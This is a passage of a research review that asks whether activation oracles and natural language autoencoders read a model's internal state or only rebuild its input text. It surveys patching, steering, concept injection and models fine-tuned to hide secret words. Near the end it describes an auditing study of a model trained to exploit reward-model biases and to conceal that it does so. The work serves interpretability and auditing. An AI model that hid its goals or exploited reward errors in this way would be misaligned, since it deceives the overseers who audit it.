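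Several of the eleven tests in Bauer and colleagues' AObench require the oracle to predict something the target model hasn't written yet, such as whether it is about to revise its reasoning, or which answer it would give to a multiple-choice question if interrupted and made to answer immediately. Another test uses models trained to hide a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. The test that Bauer and colleagues consider especially promising supplies the same tokens from different earlier contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ. They also advise anyone who writes a new test to check whether a text-only reader fails it.

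A good text reader could do well on some parts of AObench. Someone who can solve the multiple-choice question will often predict the model's answer. Other tests require the oracle to extract the numbers in an equation or identify the subject of a problem, and a perfect copy of the text would be enough for both. Bauer and colleagues' full recipe raised the overall chance-adjusted score from 0.244 to 0.435. Some of that gain could come from better recovery of the text, so the results on individual tests are more useful here than the total. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends that future evaluations always include tasks that control for text inversion and a run in which the oracle gets no activations.

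### Do models explain themselves better than other models can?

Another control keeps the activations the same but changes the verbalizer. If a model has special access to its own workings, it should describe them better than another model with equal training. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) tested this with three kinds of question.

The first test used directions in Llama-3.1-8B's activation space that each respond to a recognizable kind of text, such as the names of cities. The explainer model received a direction as a vector and had to describe what activates it. A language model then compared the description with an existing label. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain its own directions, scored 76 out of 100. Qwen3-8B scored 70 after the same training. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model from the same family, scored 64, or 74 if the researchers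 first trained a conversion between the two models' vectors. On whole activations, which were scored with a different automatic measure, the gap was wider, with Llama-3.1-8B at 50 and Qwen3-8B at 21.

However, Llama-3-8B, a separate model with the same architecture and similar training, explained Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B explained itself. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma scored 57, while the target itself scored only 43. An explainer's score generally rose with the similarity between its activations and the target's. Explainers therefore seem to benefit more from representing information in a similar way to the target than from self-knowledge.

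Singh and colleagues object that a model already works in its own representational space, while another model must first learn a translation, so the advantage follows from the architecture. Li and colleagues' test across model families fits this account. They fine-tuned Ministral to read Llama's activations, and it scored between 0 and 0.20 on the six fact-retrieval tasks. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) adds an adapter that learns the translation explicitly. With the adapter, a verbalizer from another family did well on Llama's activations, although a Llama verbalizer still did best.

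An auditor may not care whether a verbalizer has self-knowledge or merely represents information with vectors similar to the target's, as long as its descriptions are right. But that similarity should make it easier to recover both the target's conclusions and the prompt, so outperforming an outsider doesn't show which of the two the verbalizer recovered.

The objection doesn't apply to a second result from Li, Guo and colleagues, in which the explainer got no vectors. It read a multiple-choice question that included a hint, and had to predict whether and how Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint. Qwen was exactly right 83% of the time as the explainer, and Llama 58%. But Qwen could have worked out what it would answer without the hint and reported that. Singh and colleagues call this self-simulation, and they accept that it gives a model an advantage over outsiders. For a verbalizer,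 it would amount to text inversion by a reader with the same weights as the model it explains.

Later work strengthens the case that such explanations depend on the model's own computation. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to explain its behavior, using labels that described how it behaved before the training. A penalty kept the model close to its original behavior, but the behavior still drifted slightly. On questions about hints where the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behavior 79% of the time, even though every label described the old behavior. Changes to internal activations that shifted the model's answer also tended to shift its explanation (correlation 0.89). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of itself help an outside model predict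 its behavior better than explanations by models from other families do.

These models read a question and explain themselves in ordinary text, so the results don't carry over directly to a verbalizer that works from a vector. But the results do make self-simulation a serious alternative explanation to reading the state, and using an unrelated model as the outsider will not detect it. The outsider would have to be another copy of the target, trained the same way as the verbalizer but given the full text instead of the activations.

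## Does the answer change when the state changes but the visible words do not?

A second copy of the target model might reproduce almost anything a verbalizer reports just by reading the full text. One way around this problem is to change the target's activations while keeping the text fixed. The verbalizer's answer should then change if it reads the target's state, and stay the same if it reconstructs the text. The difficulty is changing the state without also introducing new words.

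### Swapping the vector swaps the text too

A researcher runs the target model on the prompt in which Alice grew up in Lyon and on a second prompt in which she grew up in Porto, saves an activation from each run, and asks the verbalizer for Alice's country. It answers "France" for the first activation and "Portugal" for the second. The question was the same both times, so the difference must come from the activations. But the target produced the second activation while processing the word "Porto", and a verbalizer that recovers that word will answer "Portugal" whether or not the target represented the country.

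Karvonen and colleagues train their oracles to name the tokens around an activation, so even a pure text reader has had plenty of practice at following such a swap. Bauer and colleagues used a "swap test" as one of five grading criteria when they tried to improve an oracle by reinforcement learning. An answer passed if it changed when the activations came from a meaningfully different context. This catches an oracle that ignores its activations and answers from its own knowledge, but it rewards text inversion as much as reading the state. (The training raised some of their scores and lowered others.)

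### Patching in the middle of a run

Researchers more often put a saved activation back into the target model than into a verbalizer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) explains this method with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers save one component's activation during that run and insert it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

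To test a verbalizer this way, a researcher would run the target for several layers past the patch and give the verbalizer an activation from the layer it reaches. This activation reflects how the target processed the change.

The value of this test depends on how much the researcher patches. If she replaces the activations at every position of one layer with those from the Porto run, the rest of the computation will be the same as in that run, because each later layer depends only on the layer before it. The test is then equivalent to swapping vectors. Replacing the whole vector at one position, such as the city's, helps only partly, because that vector still contains the word "Porto" and attention can carry the word to later positions.

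What she wants to move is the belief about the country without the name of the city. If a direction in activation space carries that belief, she can patch along it and leave everything else in place. Let $v$ be a vector of length one in that direction, and let $a_L$ and $a_P$ be the activations from the Lyon and Porto runs. The patched activation for the Lyon prompt is

$$a_L' = a_L + (v^\top a_P - v^\top a_L)\,v$$

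The expression in brackets is the difference between the two runs along $v$. The patch removes that difference and changes nothing orthogonal to $v$, so most traces of "Lyon" should remain.

Crossing the two prompts with the two values of the country direction gives four conditions:

| Prompt | Country direction from the Lyon run | Country direction from the Porto run |
|---|---|---|
| "grew up in Lyon" | State: France. Text: France. | State: Portugal. Text: France. |
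| "grew up in Porto" | State: France. Text: Portugal. | State: Portugal. Text: Portugal. |

Patched runs can distinguish a verbalizer that reads the state from one that reads the text, whereas swapping whole vectors compares only the two unpatched runs, where state and text agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that across many such people the verbalizer answers with the second country in 5% of unpatched Lyon-type runs and 90% of unpatched Porto-type runs. If it does so in 70% of patched Lyon-type runs, changing the state while keeping the words fixed raised the rate by 65 percentage points, and changing the words as well raised it by only another 20. If the verbalizer read only the text, the rate would have stayed near 5% after the patch.

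These numbers would mean little without three checks on the patch. First, the target should answer "Portugal" when asked, since otherwise the patch may not have changed anything the target uses. Second, a model trained to rebuild text from activations should still recover "Lyon" from the patched run. If it recovers "Porto", the patch direction also encodes the city name. Third, an equally large change in an unrelated direction should not make the verbalizer output "Portugal".

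*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) comes close to the patching half of this design. It compares runs with and without a suggestion in the prompt while keeping the response text fixed. The researchers replaced activations at selected response tokens with those from the other run and let the model continue. Its output moved toward what the other prompt would have produced. Some of the patched tokens were filler, so internal states can differ in ways that affect the model's output even when the words are identical and uninformative, which is the situation a verbalizer test needs. However, the patches replaced whole activations, which could carry the words of the suggestion as well as its influence.

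### Injecting a concept

Most published tests of verbalizers use steering. Researchers add a vector that stands for a concept, rather than copying a value from another run, and ask the verbalizer what the target is thinking about.

The protocol comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), in which the steered model itself had to report the injected concept. For each of 50 words, the concept vector was the model's activation just before it responded to "Tell me about" that word, minus the average activation for other words. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 succeeded about 20% of the time.

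Huang and colleagues gave the same task to a verbalizer that works from a short list of concepts rather than from raw activations. At each token, an encoder picks the 16 most active of 32,768 learned directions, and a decoder answers questions from that list. The researchers added vectors for 58 concepts, one at a time, to Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the message "Hi." and asked whether the assistant was thinking about any specific concept. The decoder named the injected concept far more often than a LatentQA decoder or Llama itself did.

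For "Fibonacci", the decoder answered that the assistant was thinking about the Fibonacci sequence and its link to the golden ratio, which nobody could guess from the visible text, "Hi." For "Constellations", it gave a close answer, astronomy. For "Countdown", it answered "Hello", which is roughly what we would expect if it were reading only the text.

This result has two limitations. First, Huang and colleagues passed the steered activations straight to the decoder, so Llama never processed the injected concept. The test therefore shows that the decoder can name a vector, but not that it can report a concept Llama is processing. Second, the vector came from a single pair of short passages. For "Dog", the example in their instructions contrasts someone with floppy ears who loves chasing toys with someone who has children and loves chasing her dreams. The difference between the two activations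 probably contains traces of "floppy ears" and "toys". A decoder that is good at recovering text could recover those words and infer a dog, in which case it would be reading the researchers' passage rather than the user's message.

Bazzani and Mossing avoid most of this in their version for NLAs. They compute each concept's vector by averaging over 64 pairs of passages, which should largely cancel out the wording of any one passage. They add the vector at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B and read the activations at layer 24, so Qwen has twelve layers to process it. The input text is one of 48 unrelated web documents, so a verbalizer that relied on the text would describe the document instead of the concept. They also dropped "Xylophones" because its vector did not make Qwen generate text about xylophones.

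NLAs detect injected concepts in this setting, and they improve for most of their training. But the standard NLA mentioned the concept more reliably when given an activation from layer 12 or 18 than one from layer 24, even though it had trained only on layer 24. The earlier layers are closer to the injection, where the added vector is still largely intact. So at least part of the NLA's success probably comes from recognizing the researchers' vector rather than from reading what Qwen computed from it.

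Training can push a verbalizer toward describing the text. NLAs make many false claims about the documents they describe, so Bazzani and Mossing trained some of them for 50 more iterations, rewarding claims that were true of the document and penalizing false ones. The claims became more accurate, but the NLAs became worse at mentioning injected concepts. This makes sense because, if Qwen reads about tax law with "volcanoes" injected, an NLA that mentions volcanoes is right about Qwen's state but wrong about the document. The grader was supposed to ignore claims about the model's inner state, but it could easily mistake a bare mention of volcanoes for a claim about the text.

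*Steering Awareness* (2025) injected concept A into a model while the prompt named concept B, as in "I am injecting a thought about B." In a variant, the system prompt told the model that the topic was B. Despite this misleading system prompt, the model detected the injection 70% of the time at a steering strength of 2 and 84% at 16. The paper also injected random vectors of the same length, for which the right answer was that there was no injection. The steered model itself did the reporting, but the same conflict would suit a test of a verbalizer, because one that only read the text would name B.

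### Vectors that no run produced

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, built a vector that did not come from any single text. They used word-vector arithmetic, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". They ran a model on each word separately, combined three of the resulting activations, and gave the sum to an NLA. None of those three runs contained the word "queen".

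Across about 30,000 analogies and four models, the NLAs named the missing word in 80% to 87% of descriptions and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. They often mentioned the added words (27% to 34% for the "king" of each analogy and 45% to 78% for the "woman"), so Blasi Núñez and colleagues checked whether the NLAs might be recovering those words and then naming a related one. Descriptions that mentioned neither added word named the missing word even more often (91% to 95%). In analogies where the activation for "woman" alone never led the NLA to "queen", the combined vector still led it there 77% to 82% of the time.

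These figures come from the activation at the word itself. At later positions in the prompt, only the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, passed both checks.

An NLA therefore responds to the vector's content, even when that content differs from every text used to make the vector. But this isn't quite evidence that it reads a model's state, because no model was ever in the state that the combined vector describes. The sum may be close to the activation for the word "queen", in which case a verbalizer that had learned only to turn vectors back into words would also produce "queen".

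### The same words after a different beginning

Researchers can also test a verbalizer without altering any activations. They find two runs that begin differently but later contain the same stretch of words, and give the verbalizer only the activations from that stretch.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested this with 25 pairs of problems. One version of each problem was complete, such as a swimming pool 25 meters long and 10 meters wide. The other left out information, for example by giving only the pool's floor area of 250 square meters. While reasoning about either version, the target model wrote neutral phrases like "That means we only need to". They collected 54 such segments, which give no clue about whether the problem is complete, and asked the oracle whether information was missing.

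The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified what was missing. When nothing was missing, it still said something was 59% of the time, so it wasn't giving the same answer to every phrase. Its verdict seems to have varied with the phrase, but hardly ever with the problem behind it.

An oracle that relied on the local words would behave this way, but there may also have been little for it to read, because the target model either did not detect that anything was missing or did not represent the gap at those tokens. A probe trained on the same activations would help settle this. A bare yes-or-no answer can also hide a change in confidence, a concern that Bauer and colleagues raise about oracles that default to "No".

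Bauer and colleagues' own version of the test, which is part of AObench, has a more serious problem, because an oracle that reads the input text could outscore one that reads the target's state. They use questions where the target lacks a key piece of information "but does not recognise this gap". An oracle that described the target's state perfectly would report that the target sees nothing wrong, while one that reconstructed the question from the activations and spotted the gap itself would get full marks.

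Even if the oracle had passed the original test, we couldn't conclude that it had read the target's state. The text before the identical segment differs, and attention carries that difference into the activations at "That means we only need to". A verbalizer that recovered "floor area of 250 m²" from those activations could infer that the dimensions were missing. The transcript shows whether a problem states its dimensions, so by the argument in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, the activations can't add anything for a reader who has the whole prompt. Passing such a test therefore shows only that a verbalizer uses more than the local words, though failing it can count against the verbalizer if the state was there to read.

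The same is true of the AObench test that supplies identical tokens from different earlier contexts. It controls well for copying nearby words, but a verbalizer that picked up the general topic of each context would do well on it.

Jakkli and colleagues' edited-reasoning test comes closer to requiring the oracle to report a particular state. They started from cases where the oracle had correctly explained why the target was about to backtrack. They then put a different mistake into the earlier reasoning, which changed the target's reason for backtracking but not the tokens given to the oracle. In one case, the target was using an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and the edit made it check the last digit instead. The oracle received only the activations for ". Wait," in both versions, and its explanation correctly changed from the identity to the digits.

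But "units digit" appeared in the text immediately before those tokens. Across 15 edited runs in mathematics, logic and physics, every correct update repeated a keyword from just before the tokens given to the oracle.

This result doesn't prove that the oracle was only recovering words, because a state reader should also have mentioned the units digit. But we would expect a state reader to get at least some cases right where the reason for backtracking wasn't stated in the nearby text, and the oracle got none of them right. The sample is small, partly because after many edits the target either stopped backtracking or backtracked for a reason unrelated to the edit, which made those cases unusable.

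To rule out the possibility that a verbalizer is getting its answer from the prompt text, all of the text has to match across the states being compared. Researchers can change the state without changing the text by varying the model's weights or by steering. Bersia and Gaintseva vary the weights, using models that hide different words but produce the same kind of uninformative text.

### Pirates at low volume

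Jakkli and colleagues also tried steering, and here the oracle did better. They added a vector for "pirate" to the target's activations at strengths from 0 to 1 and asked the oracle five questions at each strength, including "Is the model behaving strangely?" and "What is the model thinking about?" At a strength of 0.15, the target's text was nearly the same as without steering. A language model that read only this text found nothing unusual, but the oracle detected the shift. By 0.5, the text had changed completely. At 1.0, the target only repeated the digit 4, and the oracle returned empty answers.

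Of the three tests by Jakkli and colleagues, this one gives the best evidence that verbalizers read something beyond the text. A better text reader could hardly have closed the gap, because the text contained almost no clues. Text inversion doesn't explain the result either, since a verbalizer that only recovered the input words would have given nearly the same answer when those words barely changed.

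This is only one concept, though, and pirate personas are among the examples in the oracle's training data, so the oracle may have learned to recognize "pirate" in an activation better than most other concepts. A stronger test would use many concepts from outside the training data, and include random vectors of the same length to measure how often the oracle reports a shift when the vector has no meaning. It would also read activations several layers after the injection, so that the oracle couldn't succeed just by recognizing the added vector.

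### States that no prompt could cause

Steering has a more general limitation, which Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. A model with a limited context window can receive only a finite number of prompts, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Almost all of that space corresponds to no prompt, so if we add a vector to one of these points, we should not expect to land exactly on another.

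In their notation, $F$ computes the activation at position $i$ from the earlier activations, the current token $s_i$ and the weights $\Theta$. Steering adds a multiple of $v$ at every position:

$$\tilde{r}_i = F(\tilde{r}_{<i}, s_i; \Theta) + \lambda v$$

Mishra and colleagues prove that for any other prompt, with activation $r'_k$ at position $k$,

$$P(\tilde{r}_i = r'_k) = 0$$

The proof adapts the argument by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts never produce the same activation. It covers random vectors and the usual kind of steering vector, the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. Someone could deliberately choose a vector so that the steered activation matches another prompt's, but the two runs would almost surely differ again at the next token.

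The experiments used three small models of up to about a billion parameters, and steering vectors for refusal and for an "evil" persona. For every model and prompt, the inversion algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues failed to find an exact match for the steered activations at the first token. When the algorithm was changed to accept the nearest token at each position, it usually returned the original prompt word for word, even at high steering strengths.

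That last finding is encouraging for testing verbalizers, because it suggests that steering leaves the words largely recoverable from the activations, so a verbalizer that only reads the text should keep giving its old answer. The theorem also helps, because it means that no text inverter can find a prompt that would have produced a steered activation.

A verbalizer trained on ordinary activations has never received anything quite like a steered one, so it may fail because the input is unfamiliar. Success with an injected concept also might not carry over to a concept the model arrives at by itself. Mishra and colleagues found that putting up to 64 examples of harmful compliance in the prompt could make a model stop refusing, as steering does, but adding examples moved the model's activations further from the steered ones.

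The theorem alone doesn't establish how serious this is, because it rules out only exact matches. A vector that misses a natural activation by a billionth counts as unreachable, even though no verbalizer could detect the difference. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of near matches open. Their proof also doesn't account for the rounding in quantized models, which store numbers at low precision, although a 4-bit model behaved the same way in their experiments. In practice, the seriousness depends on how far the steering moves the activation. Bazzani and Mossing's standard setting adds a vector as long as a typical activation at that layer, which is a very large change, so success at low strengths is more convincing.

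### When the patch finds a direction the model doesn't use

Patching along a direction can keep activations closer to natural values, because the amount patched in comes from a real run. But the direction may not be the one the model uses, even if patching along it changes the model's answer as intended. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

Suppose an activation contains two numbers. The first is 1 for the Lyon prompt and −1 for the Porto prompt, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 for both prompts, but if it were changed to −1, later layers would make the model output "Portugal". The model normally determines Alice's country without using either number.

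Now a researcher patches along the diagonal $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The Lyon activation is $(1,0)$, with a projection of $1/\sqrt{2}$, and the Porto activation is $(-1,0)$, with a projection of $-1/\sqrt{2}$. The formula from earlier gives

$$a_L' = (1,0) - \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0,-1)$$

The second number is now −1, and the model outputs "Portugal". The prompts differ in the number that the model doesn't use, but its answer changed because of the other number, which doesn't vary between prompts. This makes it look as though the researcher has found where the model stores the country.

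Makelov and colleagues studied GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences in which two people, say Mary and John, go to a store and John then hands something to the other. The model has to supply the name "Mary". They searched for a direction that encodes which name came first. In the MLP of layer 8, patching along the best direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%. Yet patching the entire MLP activation, which includes that direction, did not reduce the preference at all. After they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

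In a verbalizer test, the illusion could make a good verbalizer look as if it only reads the input text. Suppose the target outputs "Portugal" after the patch, so the patch seems to have worked, but the verbalizer reads close to the patch and outputs "France". The verbalizer may be describing an activation whose real representation of the country never changed. The opposite error is also possible, because a verbalizer could pick up a number that the target does not use and report it as the target's belief.

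The GPT-2 experiments suggest that researchers can catch this by also patching the whole activation, and being suspicious if that has less effect than patching one direction within it. In the example above, patching the whole activation would do nothing, since the Porto activation $(-1,0)$ leaves the second number at 0. Reading several layers later should also help, because by then a dormant pathway has had time to affect the rest of the computation. Makelov and colleagues think that directions in the residual stream, where verbalizers get their activations, are less prone to the illusion. A direction they found there flipped 75% of GPT-2's predictions, and still flipped 63% after they removed the part that later layers ignore.

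## Can a verbalizer find what a model learned in training but never says?

Steering changes a model's state without changing the text, but it can push activations to values that no prompt would produce. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because the fine-tuned model still processes the prompt in the ordinary way. Researchers can train several copies of a model on different secrets, run every copy on the same prompt, and pass the activations to a single verbalizer. If the verbalizer's answers match each copy's secret, it can't have got them from the prompt.

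### Models that hide a word

The secret is usually a single word. In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues introduced a setup, named after the party game Taboo, in which a model learns to give hints about a word such as "moon" without ever saying it. The researcher knows the right answer, and the prompt doesn't need to contain it.

Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles on twenty such models built from Gemma-2-9B-IT, each with its own secret word. They gave the models prompts like "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?", which the models had learned to deflect, and asked the oracle for the word. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original Gemma, so it hadn't learned the words from its own training. It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method using the model's internals, which converts activations directly into likely next words.

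An oracle that used only the prompt would give the same answers for all twenty models. Each model hides a different word, so such an oracle could be right at most 5% of the time. The result of 21% is low for an auditing tool but well above the 5% limit for text inversion.

The choice of tokens also mattered. The oracle did better on this task with a single activation, from the token that opens the assistant's turn, than with activations from the whole prompt. For an oracle trained only on the LatentQA data, accuracy was 21.6% with the single activation and 4.4% with the whole prompt. If the oracle were inverting the text, activations from more positions should have helped, because they make the text easier to rebuild.

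Karvonen and colleagues tried two other kinds of secret. Some models had learned to treat the user as a man or as a woman and to deny knowing which. The oracle identified the gender correctly 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other models followed a hidden instruction, which the oracle identified 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier white-box method. That instruction was in the prompt, written in base64, a standard encoding that is easy to reverse. A verbalizer could in principle recover the encoded text and decode it, so this test can't rule out text inversion.

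Each of these models reveals its secret under some circumstances. When researchers start a user's message with "The secret is" and let the model finish it, the model often outputs the secret. This method beat the oracle on one of the three tasks. Many of these secrets would not count as privileged information under the stricter definition of Li and colleagues, which requires that prompting not reveal it. They can still be used to test whether a verbalizer reads more than the text.

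### One prompt, three secrets

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* has the cleanest comparison. The researchers took four base models, from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.3-70B, and trained three copies of each, one to hide each of the words "moon", "ship" and "snow". They then applied existing NLAs, trained only on the unmodified base models, to these copies. All three copies of a base model received the same four prompts, which asked for the secret word but contained none of the three words.

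An NLA that did nothing but recover the prompt would name the two wrong words, taken together, about twice as often as the right one. Even a fondness for "moon" wouldn't change this, because it would show up equally in all three copies. The measured rates look nothing like that:

| Base model | Own word | Either other word | Own-word rate that text inversion predicts from the "other" rate |
|---|---|---|---|
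| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.2% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Text inversion can't account for either column. Given Qwen's 12.2% for the right word, it predicts about 24% for the wrong ones, but the result was 2.8%. The verbalizer's own knowledge can't explain the results either, because the same NLA read all three copies.

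At one token of a prompt that asked for the secret in one word, the NLA for Gemma-3-12B described a quiz or word puzzle for all three copies. For the copy whose secret was "moon", the explanation also predicted that something like "name of the celestial body" would follow. For "ship" it mentioned word associations for "ship", and for "snow", vocabulary about snow, ice and weather. So the explanations describe the text but also include information that the text doesn't contain.

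These rates cover only the prompt and the formatting around it. This matters because the models give hints in their replies, and an NLA that recovered a hint could guess the word from it, as another player would. With Llama, though, explanations named the word less often in the replies (15% of positions) than in the user's message (21%), which comes before the model has written anything.

The test covers three common nouns and one layer per model. It also doesn't show that an auditor who didn't know the word would spot it, since most explanations don't mention it. With a ranking based only on each token's place in the conversation, an auditor who read the top 5% of positions would find at least one relevant explanation 96% as often as one who read them all, compared with 59% for positions picked at random. However, the ranking was trained on labels that only someone who knew the secret could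 produce.

### The same reply from every model

Bersia and Gaintseva fixed the model's reply as well as the prompt. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide the word "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". When the user asked for a hint, the researchers inserted a neutral reply such as "I understand." in place of the model's answer. The oracle received only the activations from that reply.

For models trained only on the game, an oracle for the original Qwen named the hidden word 68% of the time, averaged over the five words. Other models, called strict models, learned to refuse attempts to extract the word. With the same request and the same neutral replies, the oracle named a strict model's word only 2% of the time. When users asked about something unrelated, such as 15 times 27, the oracle never named the word for either kind of model.

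A text reader would have scored the same on both kinds of model, because it would have seen the same text. One explanation for the gap is that the oracle finds the word when the model is preparing to use it. A cooperative model needs the word to answer a request for a hint, but a model about to refuse doesn't. Strict training may also have changed how the model represents the word, so that the oracle can't read it.

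### Subtracting the original model

A researcher who has the model from before fine-tuning can run both versions on the same prompt and subtract one activation from the other. Much of what the two runs share, including information about the prompt, should cancel out, and what remains should mostly reflect the fine-tuning.

Bersia and Gaintseva tried this without a verbalizer. They averaged the difference over many prompts and used the model's own output layer to rank all 151,936 tokens in its vocabulary by how well they matched the average. With the neutral replies, "leaf" ranked 138th for the model that hid it, while "book" ranked below 80,000th for its model, no better than a random word. Yet the oracle, which read ordinary activations, named "book" 98% of the time and "leaf" only 34%.

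This mismatch raises the possibility of false positives. "Book" is a natural guess for the secret word in a text, and the scores count only how often the oracle named the right word, so they don't show how often it said "book" for a model that hid something else. The strict models provide a partial check. Given the same neutral replies, the oracle said "book" in only 9% of runs of the strict model that hid it, so a default guess can't explain most of the 98%. But it named none of the other four strict models' words, so it may lean slightly toward "book". The three-secrets comparison is stronger, partly because it counts wrong words as well as right ones.

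An oracle can also describe such a difference. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on risky financial advice, dangerous sports or bad medical advice, then asked each model and its original for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They gave the oracle the differences in activations between the two models at the first ten tokens and asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An auditing agent built on GPT-5 read ten of the oracle's answers and had to infer the topic of the fine-tuning.

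The agent averaged about 2 out of 5, the score for naming the topic, and an existing method for interpreting differences did equally well. A request for a joke doesn't mention financial advice, so text inversion can't explain how the agent could name that topic correctly. However, the agent could also question the models directly, and agents that relied on questions alone scored only slightly lower. The oracle may therefore have contributed little, although it did produce usable descriptions of differences without having been trained on them.

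### Oracles that learn to overlook a secret

In the experiments so far, the verbalizer had trained on the original model. An auditor might expect better results from one trained on the very model under audit, since it would be familiar with that model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva found the opposite. The table averages their per-word results for cooperative models trained only on the game:

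| What the model was doing | Oracle trained on original Qwen | Oracle trained on a model hiding another word | Oracle trained on a model hiding the same word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Answering a demand for the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Thinking of the word on request | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Giving a fixed neutral reply | 68% | 4% | 0.4% |

(The paper presents 94%, 71% and 35% as averages over all situations, but they match its detailed results for hints alone.)

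Bersia and Gaintseva emphasize that an oracle trained on a model hiding a given word recovers that word less often than the other oracles do. The same pattern appeared with a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon". The oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a probability of 1%, while the "moon" oracle gave it 7%. For "moon", the probabilities were 24% from the "leaf" oracle and 14% from the "moon" oracle.

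The bottom row of the table matters most for the question of text inversion, because the neutral replies contain no clues to the word. In the top row, a good reader could work out the word from the hint, so a correct answer could come from solving the clue or from reading the model's state. On neutral replies, the specially trained oracles failed on almost every word, not just their own. They seem to have kept some skill at solving hints but lost most of their ability to find a word that the text doesn't suggest. If so, an auditor who tested them only on hints would badly overestimate how well they read the model's state.

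The blind oracles did not inherit the habit of avoiding the word, because they all started from the ordinary Qwen3-8B. Their blindness may come from the training questions. An oracle that trains on a "leaf" model repeatedly receives traces of "leaf", but no training question is about the secret, so the oracle may learn to ignore those traces. Removing the oracle's training changes from layers 18 to 23 partly reversed this, raising the probability of the hidden word to between 1.5 and 3 times its previous value. The oracle often names a wrong word as confidently as it would a right one, so its confidence gives little warning of the problem.

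### An audit by a verbalizer that already knew the secret

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a target model trained to hide more than a single word. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained partly on invented documents about a University of Oxford study. The study supposedly listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To pass, an auditor must discover that the target knows it is exploiting documented errors, not just that it adds chocolate to recipes.

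An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could pass with only an NLA and the ability to talk to the target. In a typical success, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA's explanations described this as an instance of known reward-model biases. Some explanations mentioned the Oxford study. Agents with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into learned concepts, did not reliably do better than agents without one. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, they usually found the invented study quickly, and the NLA added nothing.

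The NLA's training data contained none of the invented documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the target, so its weights already held what the target had learned from them. It may have found only "chocolate in an omelette" in an activation and supplied the connection to reward models from its own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the NLA inherited this knowledge, and interpret the result as NLA training drawing out what the target had learned.

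This may not matter much to an auditor who wants to learn the secret, since a copy of the model that reveals it is useful too. But the result doesn't show that the secret was in the activations. The three-secrets comparison avoids this problem by using NLAs trained on the base models. An NLA that starts from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 could do the same here. Another check would be to give the existing NLA activations from the ordinary Haiku for the same recipes. If it still mentioned reward-model biases, that information would be coming from the NLA's own weights.

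The results differed by layer, which is some evidence that the activations contributed. The NLA that worked read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a representation of reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual biases but did not mention reward models. If the NLAs had relied on memory alone, they should have done equally well at either depth. Still, these were separate training runs, and the successful NLA had an unexplained spike in mentions of reward models halfway through its training, so part of the difference could be chance.

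Activation oracles show a similar pattern. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles did worse on all three kinds of secret when reading from three-quarters of the way through the model than from the middle, but their accuracy on ordinary text classification hardly changed. A verbalizer can therefore answer questions about the text well at a layer where it misses much of the model's hidden knowledge.

### Does narrow training make secrets too easy to find?

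For models trained to hide a word, much or all of the fine-tuning is on one topic. In 2025 Minder and colleagues found that such narrow training leaves clearly readable traces in a model's activations, even on unrelated text. A verbalizer that detects such a trace has read something that isn't in the prompt, but it may not be able to find a fact that the model learned among billions of others and rarely uses.

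The usual precaution is to mix ordinary conversations into the fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues used 90% general chat for their secret-word and gender models, so their 21% already reflects this precaution. Bersia and Gaintseva trained models both with and without 50% chat, and adding chat made the trace much fainter. On unrelated requests, subtracting the original model's activations put "leaf", "moon" and "wave" between 352nd and 734th in the vocabulary for models trained only on the game, but below 20,000th for models also trained on chat.

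If the oracle had depended on that general trace, it should have done worse on the diluted models. For those models, it named the word less often on hints (78% of the time, down from 94%) and on demands for the word (40%, down from 74%), but more often with neutral replies (84%, up from 68%). It also never named the word on unrelated requests, even for the undiluted models, whose traces were strongest. These results don't fit the strongest version of the objection, that verbalizers merely detect a mark that narrow training leaves everywhere.

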